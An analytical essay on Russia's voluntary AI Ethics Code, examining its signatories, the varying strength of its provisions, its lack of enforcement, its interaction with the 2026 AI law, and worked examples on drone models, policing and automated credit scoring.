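# Russia's AI Ethics Code: its principles, rules and limits

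## What the Code is and what joining it commits an organisation to

Russia's AI Ethics Code is a set of principles and rules of conduct for people and organisations that develop, sell, use or regulate artificial intelligence. It has no legal force, organisations join it by choice, and it applies only to civil systems. The AI Alliance Russia (the Alliance), an association of large companies, drafted the text, and its members signed it in Moscow on 26 October 2021. A Commission made up of people from companies, universities and public bodies admits new signatories, keeps a public register of them and issues guidance. The Alliance runs the Commission's secretariat.

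An organisation that joins the Code agrees to follow its rules. The Code has almost no procedures for checking conduct, so the extent of this commitment depends mostly on how each rule is worded.

### Authors and signatories

All six members of the AI Alliance signed on the first day: the bank Sber, the search company Yandex, the telecoms operator MTS, the social media company VK, the oil company Gazprom Neft and the Russian Direct Investment Fund. Other companies and research organisations signed with them. The Alliance's statement on the signing credited the Presidential Administration, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development with supporting the work. The Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, was among the bodies that held discussions of the draft. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko and Sergey Kiriyenko of the Presidential Administration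 attended the ceremony. Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber said the Code was meant to build trust, because people cannot always see how an AI system reaches its decisions and will not trust the technology without rules for its ethical use. Vedyakhin also expected that trust to help the Russian AI industry grow.

Membership grew slowly until a mass signing in 2024. News items on the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* website put the total at about 30 organisations soon after the Code was first signed, more than 200 in 2023 and more than 400 by the middle of 2024. Later that year 423 organisations joined together at the International Technology Congress, which roughly doubled the total. They make up about a third of the 1,294 signatories the site counted by April 2026. Foreign organisations have joined too. The AI Alliance reported in *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025) that 33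 organisations from 22 countries had joined at one forum. An older copy of the register, Альянс в сфере ИИ's *Подписанты Кодекса этики в сфере ИИ*, includes organisations as different as the state nuclear corporation Rosatom and the property-listings company Cian.

### Whom the rules address

The Russian original, *Кодекс этики в сфере искусственного интеллекта*, calls everyone it concerns an "AI Actor". An AI Actor is any person or organisation, Russian or foreign, that takes part in the life cycle of an AI system in Russia or in relation to people who are in Russia. The definition lists developers, customers, data suppliers, experts who measure or assess models, manufacturers, owners who put a system to use, operators who keep it running, and people who write regulations and standards for AI. It also includes anyone else whose actions could affect what an AI system does, or what people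 decide with its help.

That last category is almost unlimited. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is an AI Actor, and so is the official who drafts a technical standard for it. The later English version, the AI Alliance's *AI Ethics Code* (the international edition), has the same list without the link to Russian territory. The rules are addressed to all AI Actors, but only those that join have agreed to follow them.

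### Duties, recommendations and one permission

The Code has two sections. The first contains 23 provisions on principles and conduct, in six chapters. The second contains nine provisions on how the Code applies and how organisations join it.

The 23 provisions differ in strength, as their Russian verbs show. Fourteen open with a duty. Thirteen of those use *должны* or its singular *должен*, which can mean "must" or "should". The other, on human supervision of AI systems, uses the softer *следует*, closer to "ought to". Eight open with *рекомендуется*, "it is recommended", which becomes "are encouraged to" in the international edition. One, on voluntary certification, opens with *могут*, "may".

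| Chapter | Subject | Duties | Recommendations | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protecting people's interests and rights | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Responsibility in creating and using AI | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Human responsibility for consequences | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Using AI for its purpose and where it helps people | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Putting the development of AI above competition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
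| 6 | Openness about capabilities and risks | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 14 | 8 | 1 |

The weaker wording clusters at the end. Chapter 6 has a heading about "maximum transparency", yet both of its provisions are recommendations.

Counting provisions by their opening verb is a little crude, since a few change strength partway through. The non-discrimination provision begins with a duty to check for intentional discrimination, then moves to a recommendation about software that detects and prevents it. The provision on "strong" AI, meaning systems with general abilities, begins with a recommendation that AI Actors cooperate in preventing threats from such systems and ends with a requirement that the use of these systems be under state control.

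The words "must" and "should" in the English international edition are also an unreliable guide to how strong each duty is. The Russian uses the same verb for thirteen of the fourteen duties, but the English translates it as "must" in four and "should" in nine. The Russian uses a softer verb for the remaining duty, human supervision, but the English also translates this as "should", so the distinction is lost.

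Even the provisions that say "must" create no obligation that a regulator could enforce. In the clause on joining, signatories agree to follow the Code's "recommendations", which there means the whole text, so "must" only shows what the drafters expected most firmly. Some duties, such as obeying the law and protecting personal data, repeat existing legislation. That legislation is legally binding, but it applies equally to organisations that never joined.

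### How an organisation joins

To join, an organisation applies to the Commission through a form on the website, which it can sign electronically. The Code contains no criteria for accepting or refusing an application, and an applicant does not have to show that its systems already meet the rules. Once the Commission accepts the application, the organisation's name goes into the public register.

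The next step is to appoint an ethics officer, who is responsible for carrying out the Code and answers questions about AI ethics on the organisation's behalf. The Russian wording is simply "AI Actors appoint", a plain present tense that Russian legal texts commonly use to state a requirement. The Code only recommends a deadline, which is on joining, if possible, or within two months, so a signatory that takes longer breaks no rule.

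Signatories may also set up an internal ethics commission for topical or disputed questions. The text joins the officer and the commission with "and/or", so a signatory could argue that it doesn't need to appoint an officer if it has a commission.

After that, participation is largely voluntary. AI Actors may compile a collection of the best and worst ways organisations have handled ethical problems, provided the public can read it. The Commission has a working group for this, led by Alexander Krainov of Yandex, and others for risk assessment, medicine, education, justice and journalism. The drafters also recommended checklists and manuals to help signatories apply the rules. The Commission has issued recommendations on self-driving cars, the transparency of algorithms and digital simulations, and in 2024 it produced the White Paper, a book of answers to 42 ethical questions about AI. The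 main Code also leaves room for sector-specific documents, and the Alliance has presented a separate code for medicine and healthcare.

For a company without its own ethics staff, this guidance may be the most useful part of joining. The other practical requirements are small: a form, a named contact person and a public commitment.

### What happens to a signatory that ignores the rules

The Code contains no audit, no penalty and no procedure for expelling a signatory. It does allow voluntary certification to be set up, which is the nearest thing to an outside check. Under such a system, AI Actors may have their systems tested against the law and the Code and may label those that pass.

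Anyone who comes across an unethical use of AI can complain through the website, and the Commission undertakes to review the complaint and reply. It publishes the most important and most frequent questions with its answers. The Code specifies no consequences if a complaint turns out to be justified.

The Code offers a mild incentive instead of sanctions. Joining the Code and following it "may be taken into account" when an AI Actor receives support, or in other dealings with AI Actors or among them. A ministry could consider this when awarding a grant, or a company when choosing a supplier. The clause doesn't specify who decides or how much membership should count. Anyone can check the register to see whether an organisation has joined, but confirming that it follows the rules would take an inspection, and the Code provides for none. The incentive is therefore likely to reward organisations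 for joining, whether or not they comply.

The Commission's working group on the effectiveness of the Code could close that gap. Its tasks include drawing up criteria for compliance and assessing signatories against them. The website's front page gives the number of signatories but not how many comply. Independence is also a problem, because two of the group's six members come from signatories and would be judging signatories, including their own employers. Andrey Neznamov, who chairs the Commission, is a managing director at Sberbank, and the other member comes from the Skolkovo Foundation.

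Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime made the main criticism of this arrangement early on, in *The limitation of ethics-based approaches to regulating artificial intelligence* (2022). Drawing on 50 interviews, they argued that Russia had relied on unenforceable principles and had left industry to regulate itself. They described this as a gift to industry and thought it invited "ethics washing", in which a company publicly commits to ethics to look responsible, without changing what it does.

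The text of the Code supports them on enforcement, and the Alliance's own account of the drafting shows that the regulated companies played a large part. Papyshev and Yarime established that the Code's design would let ethics washing pass unnoticed. The interviews cannot show whether signatories have in fact behaved cynically, because most of the organisations now on the register had not yet joined in 2022.

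Defenders of soft rules argue that they respond to new developments faster than legislation does. Vedomosti's *Объединения и институты развития, формирующие правила игры* (2026), an article in the business daily's partner supplement, makes this argument and credits the Commission with maintaining a layer of "soft law". The supplement is a sympathetic source, but the history of Russian AI legislation gives the claim some support. Parliament passed the country's first federal law on AI almost five years after the Code was signed. The law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a presidential council on civil legislation criticised the original draft, and that the version the lower house adopted was a framework that works mainly through incentives.

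In a post on the Federation Council's website, *Новый закон создаёт понятные правила для развития ИИ*, Senator Artem Sheikin wrote that rules that are too strict can hold back development, while a lack of clear requirements raises the risks for citizens, business and the state. Sheikin was defending the new law's light framework, but his point about strict rules is an equally good argument for a voluntary code.

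Both points are good reasons to handle new questions through guidance before writing statutes, but neither is a reason for the Code to have no way to remove a signatory that ignores the guidance. A removal rule would not slow down the Commission's advice or burden any organisation that had not volunteered, so the critics have the stronger case on accountability.

### How the 2026 AI law narrows the Code

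The Code applies only to ethical questions that Russian legislation and technical regulation do not "currently" regulate, so each new statute can narrow the Code's scope. An organisation that joined in 2021 may find by 2027 that the law governs a matter once left to its own ethical judgement.

The largest change so far is the federal law on support for the development of AI technologies, No. 243-FZ, signed on 26 July 2026 (the 2026 AI law). According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), the first draft covered the whole AI market and divided liability in detail among those involved. The final version is narrower and deals with large foundation models. These are programs that perform intellectual tasks at or above a human level, serve as a base for other software, suit many tasks and have at least one billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

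Within that group, the law creates two classes, "sovereign" and "national" models. For both, the developer must be a Russian company under Russian control, and the data centres must be Russian-owned and located in Russia. A sovereign model's developer must also control every stage of its development and be able to reproduce the whole process, while a national model may contain open-source components. In return, developers can receive state support, and the government may reserve certain sectors for these models.

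Their developers must secure the models, set rules for operating them and keep technical documentation good enough for a safety assessment. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Совет Федерации одобрил базовый закон о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026) quotes a digital ministry official who gave YandexGPT and Sber's GigaChat as examples of the two classes. Yandex and Sber, two of the Code's first signatories, are therefore likely to be among the first developers with these statutory duties.

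The law's general provisions came into force on 1 September 2026, and the developers' duties and the labelling rules take effect on 1 March 2027. According to the law firm SL Legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026), those who break the law will be liable, but the authorities have not yet set specific penalties. Vedomosti counted more than ten references in the law to acts that the government and other bodies have yet to issue.

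Under the law, a person who creates audio or visual material with a large foundation model may choose to attach a notice that AI was used. The model's owner must make it possible to embed the notice in the file, and large online platforms must let users display one when they post. The platform requirement applies to services that let users keep personal pages and share information, have more than 500,000 visitors in Russia in a day, carry information in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, and are open to advertising aimed at consumers in the country.

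Venzhega (2026) reported in *Кнопка для нейросети* that using the label is voluntary and that platforms do not have to look for unlabelled material themselves. An earlier draft made labelling compulsory, but that requirement was gone by June, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Sheikin defended the voluntary approach as more flexible and less of a burden on users and platforms.

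It is less clear how the law deals with ethics. Melnikova (2026), in *Госдума приняла закон о регулировании ИИ-технологий. Что нужно знать*, published in Izvestia, says it establishes "norms of ethics". The Moscow city news agency notes in *Госдума приняла закон о поддержке развития ИИ* that the law also contains general principles for regulating large foundation models. Yet neither SL Legal nor Pepeliaev Group describes any provision on ethics as such. The closest thing in their summaries is the requirement that a model comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" to gain sovereign or national status. The government has not yet set the procedure for confirming compliance. This requirement applies to the models of developers that want the status, whereas the Code mostly covers the conduct of everyone involved.

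For now, the law covers only a limited part of what the Code covers. It doesn't apply to a credit-scoring program with a few million parameters, or to most specialised systems of that size. Even for the largest models, the safety duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national ones. The Code also has a recommendation on telling people that they are talking to a machine, which is different from labelling a video. Neither law firm lists such disclosure among the law's requirements. The government's forthcoming acts could change the law's scope again, and breaking them, unlike breaking the Code, will carry legal liability.

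## Human-centred principles, risk assessment and the exclusion of military uses

Provision 1.1 opens the Code's rules of conduct and takes priority over the rest. In the AI Alliance's international edition, the provision's human-centred approach is the "basic ethical principle and central criterion" for judging how AI Actors behave. An ethics officer or Commission member with a hard case should therefore start with this provision.

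### What counts as human-centred

Under the first sentence of 1.1, people, their rights and their freedoms "must be treated as the greatest value" as AI develops. This wording is close to Article 2 of the Russian Constitution.

The Code says AI technologies should help people to realise their abilities, or at least not hinder them, so a system that leaves people no better off still complies. Developers should also take account of core values: human cognitive abilities and creativity; moral, spiritual and cultural values; cultural and linguistic diversity; and the traditions and foundations of nations, peoples, and ethnic and social groups.

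Rights and traditions can conflict. Suppose a young woman from a religious family asks a chatbot how to refuse a marriage her parents have arranged. A frank answer would support her freedom to choose, but a developer who made the chatbot steer her back to her parents could claim to be preserving her community's traditions. Two traditions can also conflict, for instance when a school buys one AI history tutor for children of two peoples with rival accounts of the same war.

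The Code has no rule for such cases, where rights and traditions conflict. The best argument for putting the young woman first is that rights are the "greatest value" in the Code, while the Russian verb used for the other values, *учитывать*, only means "take into account". That reading is reasonable, but the central criterion is the whole approach in 1.1, which includes traditions, so a signatory that took the parents' side could cite the same provision.

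The emphasis on tradition matches official policy. Pomozova and Litvak (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics as a Realm of International Discursive Competition*, cite Vladimir Putin's view that traditional culture and the ideals of writers such as Tolstoy and Chekhov ought to regulate technological progress. The 2026 AI law similarly pairs human rights and freedoms with respect for traditional Russian spiritual and moral values in its principles, according to Open Systems's *Путин подписал базовый закон о регулировании ИИ* (2026). In Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko said the government wanted to give Russian AI "its own color".

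The Code is more pluralistic here than the law, which refers to one set of Russian values. The Code refers to diversity and to the traditions of many peoples and groups. The law's version will matter more for developers seeking sovereign or national status.

More guidance may come. The Alliance's website has news about a Russian advisory council on AI ethics that includes representatives of traditional religions. A separate international council, with 40 members from 23 countries, is preparing a document on how different cultures interpret shared ethical principles.

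### Autonomy and the duty to forecast harm to thinking

Under provision 1.2, AI Actors should take the measures needed to preserve people's autonomy, free will and right to choose. They should also preserve human intellectual abilities, which the provision treats as valuable in themselves and as a foundation of modern civilisation.

Under the next duty, which is unusual, AI Actors should forecast while creating a system how it might damage the development of people's cognitive abilities, and they should not develop systems designed to cause such damage. The Russian original places the forecast at the creation stage, which according to the preamble includes design, construction and piloting. The English edition places it at "the earliest stages" of creation. A developer who read only the English could stop forecasting before the pilot, which provides the first evidence from users.

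The forecast covers much more than the ban on purposeful harm. For example, a company that builds a program to write school essays may well predict that pupils who rely on it will get less practice at writing and arguing. But the company isn't trying to make pupils worse at writing, so the ban does not apply. It still has the general duty to take "necessary measures" to preserve intellectual abilities, but it decides for itself which measures are necessary. It might add a mode that gives hints instead of finished text, or just put a warning on the login page.

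Hardly any developers intend to weaken people's minds, so the ban would cover few products. The clearest example is probably an app designed to wear down its users' self-control.

A good forecast is also hard to make, because effects on learning may take years to appear and depend on how schools use a program as well as on its design. The Code does not specify a method or time period for the forecast, or require a written record of it. *The White Paper of ethics in the field of artificial intelligence* (Neznamov, 2024) includes some related questions, such as whether it is ethical to limit children's use of AI for learning outside school.

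### How the risk-based approach works

Provision 2.1 sets the general rule that the greater the risk a system poses to people and society, the more attention AI Actors should give to its ethics and the more they should do about it. A program that helps decide who gets a transplant, for example, needs much more attention and action than a spam filter.

When assessing risk under the Code, AI Actors should consider how likely a harm is and how large it could be, in both the short and the long term, and include possible risks as well as known ones. The Code doesn't explain how to combine these factors. One common method is to multiply likelihood by scale. This treats a fault that is certain to injure one person as equal to a fault with a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a thousand people, because the expected number of injuries is one in both cases. Many people would want stronger precautions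 against the mass accident. The Code allows either view, and it doesn't specify how much weight to give a harm in twenty years compared with a harm next month.

For decisions about the use of AI that matter to the whole of society and the state, 2.1 adds a scientifically sound, interdisciplinary forecast of the social and economic consequences, together with a study of possible changes in society's values and culture. In the Russian original, this study should take account of "national priorities", a phrase missing from the international edition. An official planning to automate a public service could use that phrase to weigh cultural risks against goals such as technological independence.

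Provision 1.5 describes a risk assessment that covers social consequences and "humanitarian impact", meaning the effect on human rights and freedoms. It encourages AI Actors to look at different stages of a system's life, including the assembly of its training data, and to monitor the risks over the long term. They should also consider how one stage depends on another. For example, if a hospital retrained a diagnostic model on records the model had helped to write, an early error could pass into every later version.

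Matching effort to risk is a duty under the code, but assessing the risk is only a recommendation. An organisation that skips the assessment has no way to show that its effort is proportionate. The duty is therefore best read as implying at least some assessment, though an informal discussion might be enough.

The wording on outside review is weaker still. For "critical applications" in "special cases", the Russian text merely welcomes (*приветствуется*) a risk assessment by a neutral third party or an authorised official body. The English version uses "encouraged" both here and for ordinary recommendations, which hides the difference. The review must not harm the system's performance or information security, and must protect the developer's intellectual property and trade secrets.

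Those conditions are understandable, since a reviewer who leaked a model's code could do damage. But a developer could also cite them to turn away almost anyone who wanted to examine the training data. The Code appoints nobody to decide whether such an objection is fair, and it does not define "critical" or "special".

The Code does not contain risk classes, thresholds for extra duties, or a list of documents that an AI Actor must produce. The preamble mentions a system's class and risk level, but only as matters that later sector documents might take into account. Two signatories could therefore give the same diagnostic program opposite risk ratings and both comply with the Code.

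A shared method of assessing risk would help, and provision 2.1 of the Code recommends developing one. The task belongs to a Commission working group led by Anna Abramova of MGIMO, Russia's diplomatic university, and Daria Chirva of ITMO University. Three of its eight members come from Sberbank, Yandex and MTS. As of April 2026, the Alliance's website linked to documents from the working groups on best practices and on the Code's effectiveness, but to none from the risk group. The group may have published a methodology elsewhere.

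Under provision 2.3, an AI Actor that could reasonably foresee that its work might have morally unacceptable consequences should act to prevent or limit them. (The English edition mistranslates this as "prohibit or limit".) The test of foresight applies to each AI Actor separately. For example, a firm that supplies street photographs may have no reason to expect that a customer will use them to track protesters, even though the customer knows this. Limiting the consequences is enough, so 2.3 doesn't oblige anyone to abandon a project.

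AI Actors should use the Code's provisions and mechanisms, including ethics officers and the Commission, to decide what is morally unacceptable. Those provisions include 1.1, which does not rank the rights and traditions it lists, so the answer in a hard case will depend heavily on who decides.

### The no-harm rule and weapons

Provision 2.4 has the most absolute wording in the Code. Under it, AI Actors should not allow anyone to use AI to harm people's life or health, the property of citizens and organisations, or the environment. It also rules out any use, including design, development and testing, of a system "capable of purposefully causing harm" to them. The rule has no exception for low risk, good reasons or self-defence.

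How much rule 2.4 covers depends on the word "purposefully". It makes more sense to limit the rule to systems that can aim at harm as part of what they do, because a rule against every system that a malicious person could turn to harm would outlaw most robots and every self-driving car. Even the narrower reading is strict. It could cover a security firm's program that breaks into clients' networks to find weaknesses and is also able to wreck them, and 2.4 leaves it unclear whether the client's consent makes a difference.

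The preamble limits the Code to systems used "exclusively for civil (nonmilitary) purposes", so the no-harm rule in 2.4 does not apply to military ones. Without that limit, 2.4 would also rule out weapons. Under its wording, nobody should even test a missile that uses AI to pick out its target, because such a missile exists to cause harm. The Code neither approves nor condemns autonomous weapons, whereas the UNESCO Recommendation takes a position on leaving life-and-death decisions to AI.

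The Code's military exclusion applies to AI systems, not to organisations. Rosatom, a signatory, builds nuclear power stations and also makes Russia's nuclear warheads. The Code covers Rosatom's civil AI systems but not its military ones.

### A drone model with civil and military buyers

The word "exclusively" makes the military exclusion unclear when a product has both civilian and military customers. Suppose a company trains a vision model that lets drones recognise people and vehicles, and sells it both to a mountain rescue service and to an army that uses it to find targets.

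One could treat the model as a single system. Because the army uses it, its use is not exclusively civil, so the whole product falls outside the Code, including the copies on the rescue drones. This follows the wording closely, but it would oddly let a company drop its commitments to civil customers by making one military sale.

Alternatively, one could look at each use separately, so that the Code would apply to the rescue drones but not to the army's. This is difficult for the work the company did before either sale, because it trained one model on one set of images, and 2.4 covers design and testing as well as operation. If the engineers already knew that the model would guide weapons, either the no-harm rule forbade the training or the military purpose exempted the training from the Code.

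On its website, however, the Alliance describes the Code as applying only to "civil developments", which suggests that the Code's scope depends on what the company set out to build. On that reading, the Code would still cover a model designed for rescue work when an army bought it, and the no-harm rule would seem to forbid the sale.

Judging each use separately best fits the Code's purpose, because civil customers stay protected whatever else the company sells. The Commission could confirm this approach in guidance, or a sector document could settle the question.

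The 2026 AI law is unlikely to help. As Denuo points out, it does not cover computer vision or other specialised systems, although it might cover a very large general-purpose model that also handles images. Ordinary arms and export law applies to the military sale in any case.

### Policing

The Code doesn't mention the police. Its preamble excludes only military uses and explains "civil" as "nonmilitary", so its plain wording covers police systems. The Commission seems to agree, since Neznamov's White Paper includes questions on the ethics of using AI for mass video surveillance and for predicting crimes. Some bodies are harder to classify. For example, Russia's National Guard helps to police public gatherings, but its founding law defines it as a military organisation.

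About a third of Russia's one million surveillance cameras have facial recognition, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Russia* (2026), an Oxford survey of AI in criminal justice. The Moscow metro has its own system, Sfera, which the authorities have used to flag and detain people, including journalists. Another system predicts where in Moscow crime is more likely. The survey also cites research crediting AI video surveillance with helping to solve 70% of the city's criminal cases. But in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights described Moscow's live facial recognition as highly intrusive.

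If a police force or its supplier joined the Code, it would commit itself to treating human rights as the greatest value, and the recommended assessment of effects on rights would be directly relevant. The no-harm rule would offer less protection because it covers life, health, property and the environment, but not liberty or privacy. A camera system that led to a journalist's detention would not obviously break it, so a complaint would have to rest on provisions more open to interpretation, such as 1.1 or the rule on morally unacceptable consequences.

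Statutes on the police, personal data and criminal procedure already govern some of this work, which also narrows the Code's role here. But the Blavatnik School of Government notes that legislators wrote none of them with AI specifically in mind, which leaves many ethical questions open.

### Separate rules for defence and security in the 2026 AI law

The 2026 AI law takes a different approach to defence and security. It allows other federal laws or presidential acts to set special rules for large foundation models in these fields. According to the Moscow city news agency's summary of the adopted text, the fields also include covert investigative work, public order, road safety, counter-terrorism, money laundering, emergencies, diplomacy and public administration. The clause covered only the use of such models when the bill passed its first reading, according to the agency's earlier report,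 but the final version also covers their development and introduction.

The clause only permits special rules for defence. It doesn't set those rules or exempt defence from the law, so any later rules could be stricter or looser than the general ones. The president can issue them without a vote in parliament.

The clause also covers far more than the Code's military exclusion. A ministry that uses a large language model to draft letters is a civil user under the Code, but special rules for public administration could apply to it. Specialised facial recognition systems, however, would mostly be unaffected.

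### Self-improving and general AI

The Code mentions recursive self-improvement only in the heading of provision 2.9, "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems". Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves its own design, and the improved version then improves it further. The text below the heading covers "strong" AI, which the Russian text also calls "universal" and the international edition calls "general". It encourages cooperation, including to prevent threats and to find and check information about how people might create such systems. Under the provision, use of the technology should be under state control.

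The Code does not explain how general a system must be to count as general AI. For definitions, the Russian text relies on existing legislation, strategies and technical standards, and the 2026 AI law makes the distinction less clear. The law describes large foundation models as handling many tasks at a human level, which closely resembles general AI, and its definition of AI as a whole includes the ability of a system to improve its own functions. If these definitions applied to 2.9, ordinary chatbots might need state control, which the drafters probably did not intend in 2021.

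"Control" is just as vague. It could mean a licence, regular inspections or state ownership. The international edition also doesn't specify which state should have control, which matters for a signatory that develops a system in one country and sells it in another.

A more serious gap is that state control applies only to use. A system might improve itself during development, before anyone decided to use it, and at that stage provision 2.9 only encourages cooperation. Companies have good reasons to withhold information about how to build a more general system, since competitors would want it. The provision creates no channel for sharing such information safely and no procedure to follow if someone finds a threat.

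This light approach fits government policy. According to Pomozova and Litvak, Putin responded to calls for a moratorium on generative AI by arguing that nobody can prohibit technological development. They also quote Russia's national AI strategy, under which the spread of ethical norms "should not hinder the pace" of developing and introducing AI. Provision 2.9 has no mechanism for a pause. If a signatory's system began to improve itself, the signatory would have to rely on 2.3, a general duty to prevent or limit reasonably foreseeable consequences.

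## Rules on responsibility, non-discrimination, transparency and identifying AI to users

Suppose a 68-year-old retired teacher applies for a loan through the chatbot on her bank's website. The chatbot collects her details and passes them to a scoring model, a program that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. The model rejects her application within seconds, and the chatbot tells her. No employee has looked at the application. The bank has joined the Code, and it bought the model from another company.

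Lending of this kind is already routine at the largest Russian banks. In a 2025 survey, the Bank of Russia found that 11 of the 12 systemically important banks used AI in credit scoring, at least as a pilot (*Применение искусственного интеллекта на финансовом рынке*, consultation paper, 2025). Representatives of these banks said AI worked almost entirely on its own when scoring individuals and small businesses. People mostly build the models, check them and decide when to launch them, but they must still take part in decisions on large or complex loans. The banking sector as a whole is well behind, with only 24% of the surveyed banks using AI permanently.

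### Who answers for the refusal

Under provision 3.2, AI Actors should not transfer "the right to responsible moral choice" to an AI system. The Code doesn't define moral choice, and a bank could fairly describe a credit score as a prediction. On that view, the moral choice comes earlier, when the bank decides how much risk to accept, and under 3.2 people should make that decision. For example, if the bank lends only to applicants whose estimated risk of default is below 8%, lowering the limit to 6% would prevent some bad loans but also exclude more people who would have repaid.

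The wording of 3.1 counts against a stricter reading, under which every refusal involves a moral choice because it affects someone's life, and fully automatic lending therefore breaks the rule. The provision refers to "socially and legally significant decisions and actions of AI systems", so the drafters evidently expected systems to make such decisions.

The code requires someone to answer for all the consequences of using AI. The word in the Russian original is *человек*, a human being, but a bracket after it extends the meaning to legal entities. A bank that uses AI to assess applicants can therefore answer as a company, without naming any employee. This helps an applicant who wants compensation, because a bank can pay more than an employee can, but it also means that nobody in particular has to feel responsible for how the model treats people.

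Provision 2.2 divides responsibility among AI Actors. Suppose a data supplier confused the teacher with a namesake who had defaulted. The supplier made the error, the developer could have built in a check, and the bank could have asked her to confirm the record. Under 2.2, each one's responsibility should match the nature and extent of the damage and take account of its role and its "possible and real influence" on the harm. Because possible influence counts, a bank that could have tested the model can't excuse itself by showing that it never did.

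The Code has no method for calculating these shares of responsibility. Provision 3.2 recommends, but does not require, working out who is responsible for what. If the three companies never did so, each could accept the principle and still blame the other two.

Neznamov's White Paper discusses the developer's share of responsibility in its eighth question, using medicine as the example. According to the paper, sector legislation almost always settles legal responsibility. Where the legislation doesn't, a developer may be ethically responsible for hiding known errors, failing to correct faults or giving too little information about risks. A developer who has clearly explained the risks and limits to doctors usually isn't ethically responsible.

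Under the White Paper's answer, a developer who had warned a bank that its lending model was unreliable for people over 65 would not be responsible for the damage. That is hard to reconcile with 2.2, because the developer still influenced the damage despite the warning and may be the only one able to fix the fault. The answer works better for limits that no developer could remove, such as a lack of data on people who have never borrowed.

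Deputy Prime Minister Chernyshenko cited the responsibility rule in a lecture at the International Youth Festival in September 2026. According to RT's *Чернышенко рассказал о российском Кодексе этики искусственного интеллекта* (2026), he read out an extract from the Code saying that a human must remain responsible for decisions based on AI recommendations. But the sentence is a paraphrase, and it is narrower than 3.2. It describes a person who decides after taking advice from a program, while 3.2 also covers cases where the model itself decides, as in the teacher's case.

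Two weeks later, Oleg Kipkaev of the Prosecutor General's Office warned against arrangements in which a person is formally responsible for a decision but cannot change it. A branch manager whose name appears under automatic refusals would be in that position. Litvinov's *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ* (2026) reports that Kipkaev wanted to separate the responsibilities of the developer, the organisation that introduces a system and the person who uses its output. He also thought systems that evaluate people need different rules from those that translate text.

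### Supervision and the power to cancel a decision

Provision 3.1 partly addresses Kipkaev's concern. AI Actors should ensure "comprehensive human supervision of any AI system", to an extent that depends on the system's purpose, for example by recording people's significant decisions or keeping logs of the system's operation. A bank would need the record of decisions to show who approved the 8% limit, and the logs to show which data the model used to score the teacher.

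AI Actors should also make it possible for a person to cancel or prevent socially and legally significant decisions where this is "reasonably applicable". The qualifier makes sense for a self-driving car that brakes in a fraction of a second, because nobody can undo the braking afterwards. A bank could hardly use it to exempt loan decisions, since an employee can reopen the application. The bank also couldn't object that checking every refusal by hand would cost too much, because 3.1 only requires that someone be able to cancel a decision.

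The greater weakness of 3.1 is that it gives applicants no right to ask for human review of a refusal. A bank could comply by giving a risk manager the power to overturn refusals, even if customers had no way to reach that manager. Bank representatives also told the Bank of Russia in interviews that the review of scoring decisions is fully automatic. If that means no employee can overturn a refusal, it is hard to reconcile with 3.1.

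The White Paper is more favorable to applicants. Its sixth answer treats the right to challenge an AI decision as fundamental, but unnecessary for uses such as film recommendations and suggested driving routes. It also cites an American law firm's concern that human review of every disputed decision could hold back innovation. It recommends a way to challenge decisions in areas that need one. Loan refusals seem a clear example because they can change how someone lives. But the White Paper is only guidance, so a bank without an appeals procedure breaks no rule in the Code.

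### A refusal because of age

Under provision 1.4, AI Actors should take measures to verify that the algorithms and data they use to classify people "do not entail intentional discrimination". For example, if a bank had deliberately set its model to reject everyone over 65, these measures should detect it.

Provision 1.4 of the Code, on non-discrimination, lists race, nationality, sex, political views, religious beliefs, age, social and economic status, and information about private life. It makes an exception for rules that treat groups of users differently on the basis of these traits. If the AI Actor has openly declared such rules, they do not count as discrimination. For example, suppose a bank refuses a teacher because of its age limit. If the bank has published that limit on its website, it has not discriminated against her under the Code, even though she gets the same refusal for the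 same reason as she would if the limit were unpublished.

Without the exception, a children's version of a chatbot or a cheaper account for pensioners might look like discrimination. But the exception doesn't require the difference in treatment to be fair or relevant to the service, and it covers race and religion on the same terms as age. The separate duty to obey the law would still rule out many declared policies. Where the law allows a policy, though, the bank only has to declare it, and the Code doesn't specify how prominently, so a clause deep in the user agreement might be enough.

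The exception appears in brackets after the recommendation on software against discrimination, so it may not limit the duty to check for intentional discrimination. This narrower reading would help the teacher, but it is a little strained, because the bracketed text concerns what counts as discrimination.

### Bias that nobody intended

A bank can treat older people worse without setting an age limit. Suppose it trained its lending model on past loans, and its branches had for years turned most pensioners away. The data would then contain little evidence of how well older borrowers repay. Deleting applicants' ages wouldn't solve this, because pension income indicates age.

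Suppose the bank tests the model on 1,000 past borrowers under 65 and 1,000 over 65, all of whom repaid. The model would have rejected 50 of the younger group and 200 of the older one, so an older borrower who would repay is four times as likely to be refused a loan. Nobody at the bank intended this, so the duty in 1.4 doesn't cover it. For unintended bias, the provision only recommends methods and software that detect and prevent it.

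Other provisions partly fill the gap. Rule 2.6 requires AI Actors to use high-quality, representative data, which these loan records arguably are not. The precaution rule in 2.3 could apply once the bank can foresee the harm. Because the Code doesn't define "intentional", the teacher could also argue that the discrimination became intentional if the bank saw the test results and changed nothing. Russian criminal law treats knowingly allowing harm as a form of intent. Unfortunately, this argument would also make a bank safer from the accusation if it never ran the test.

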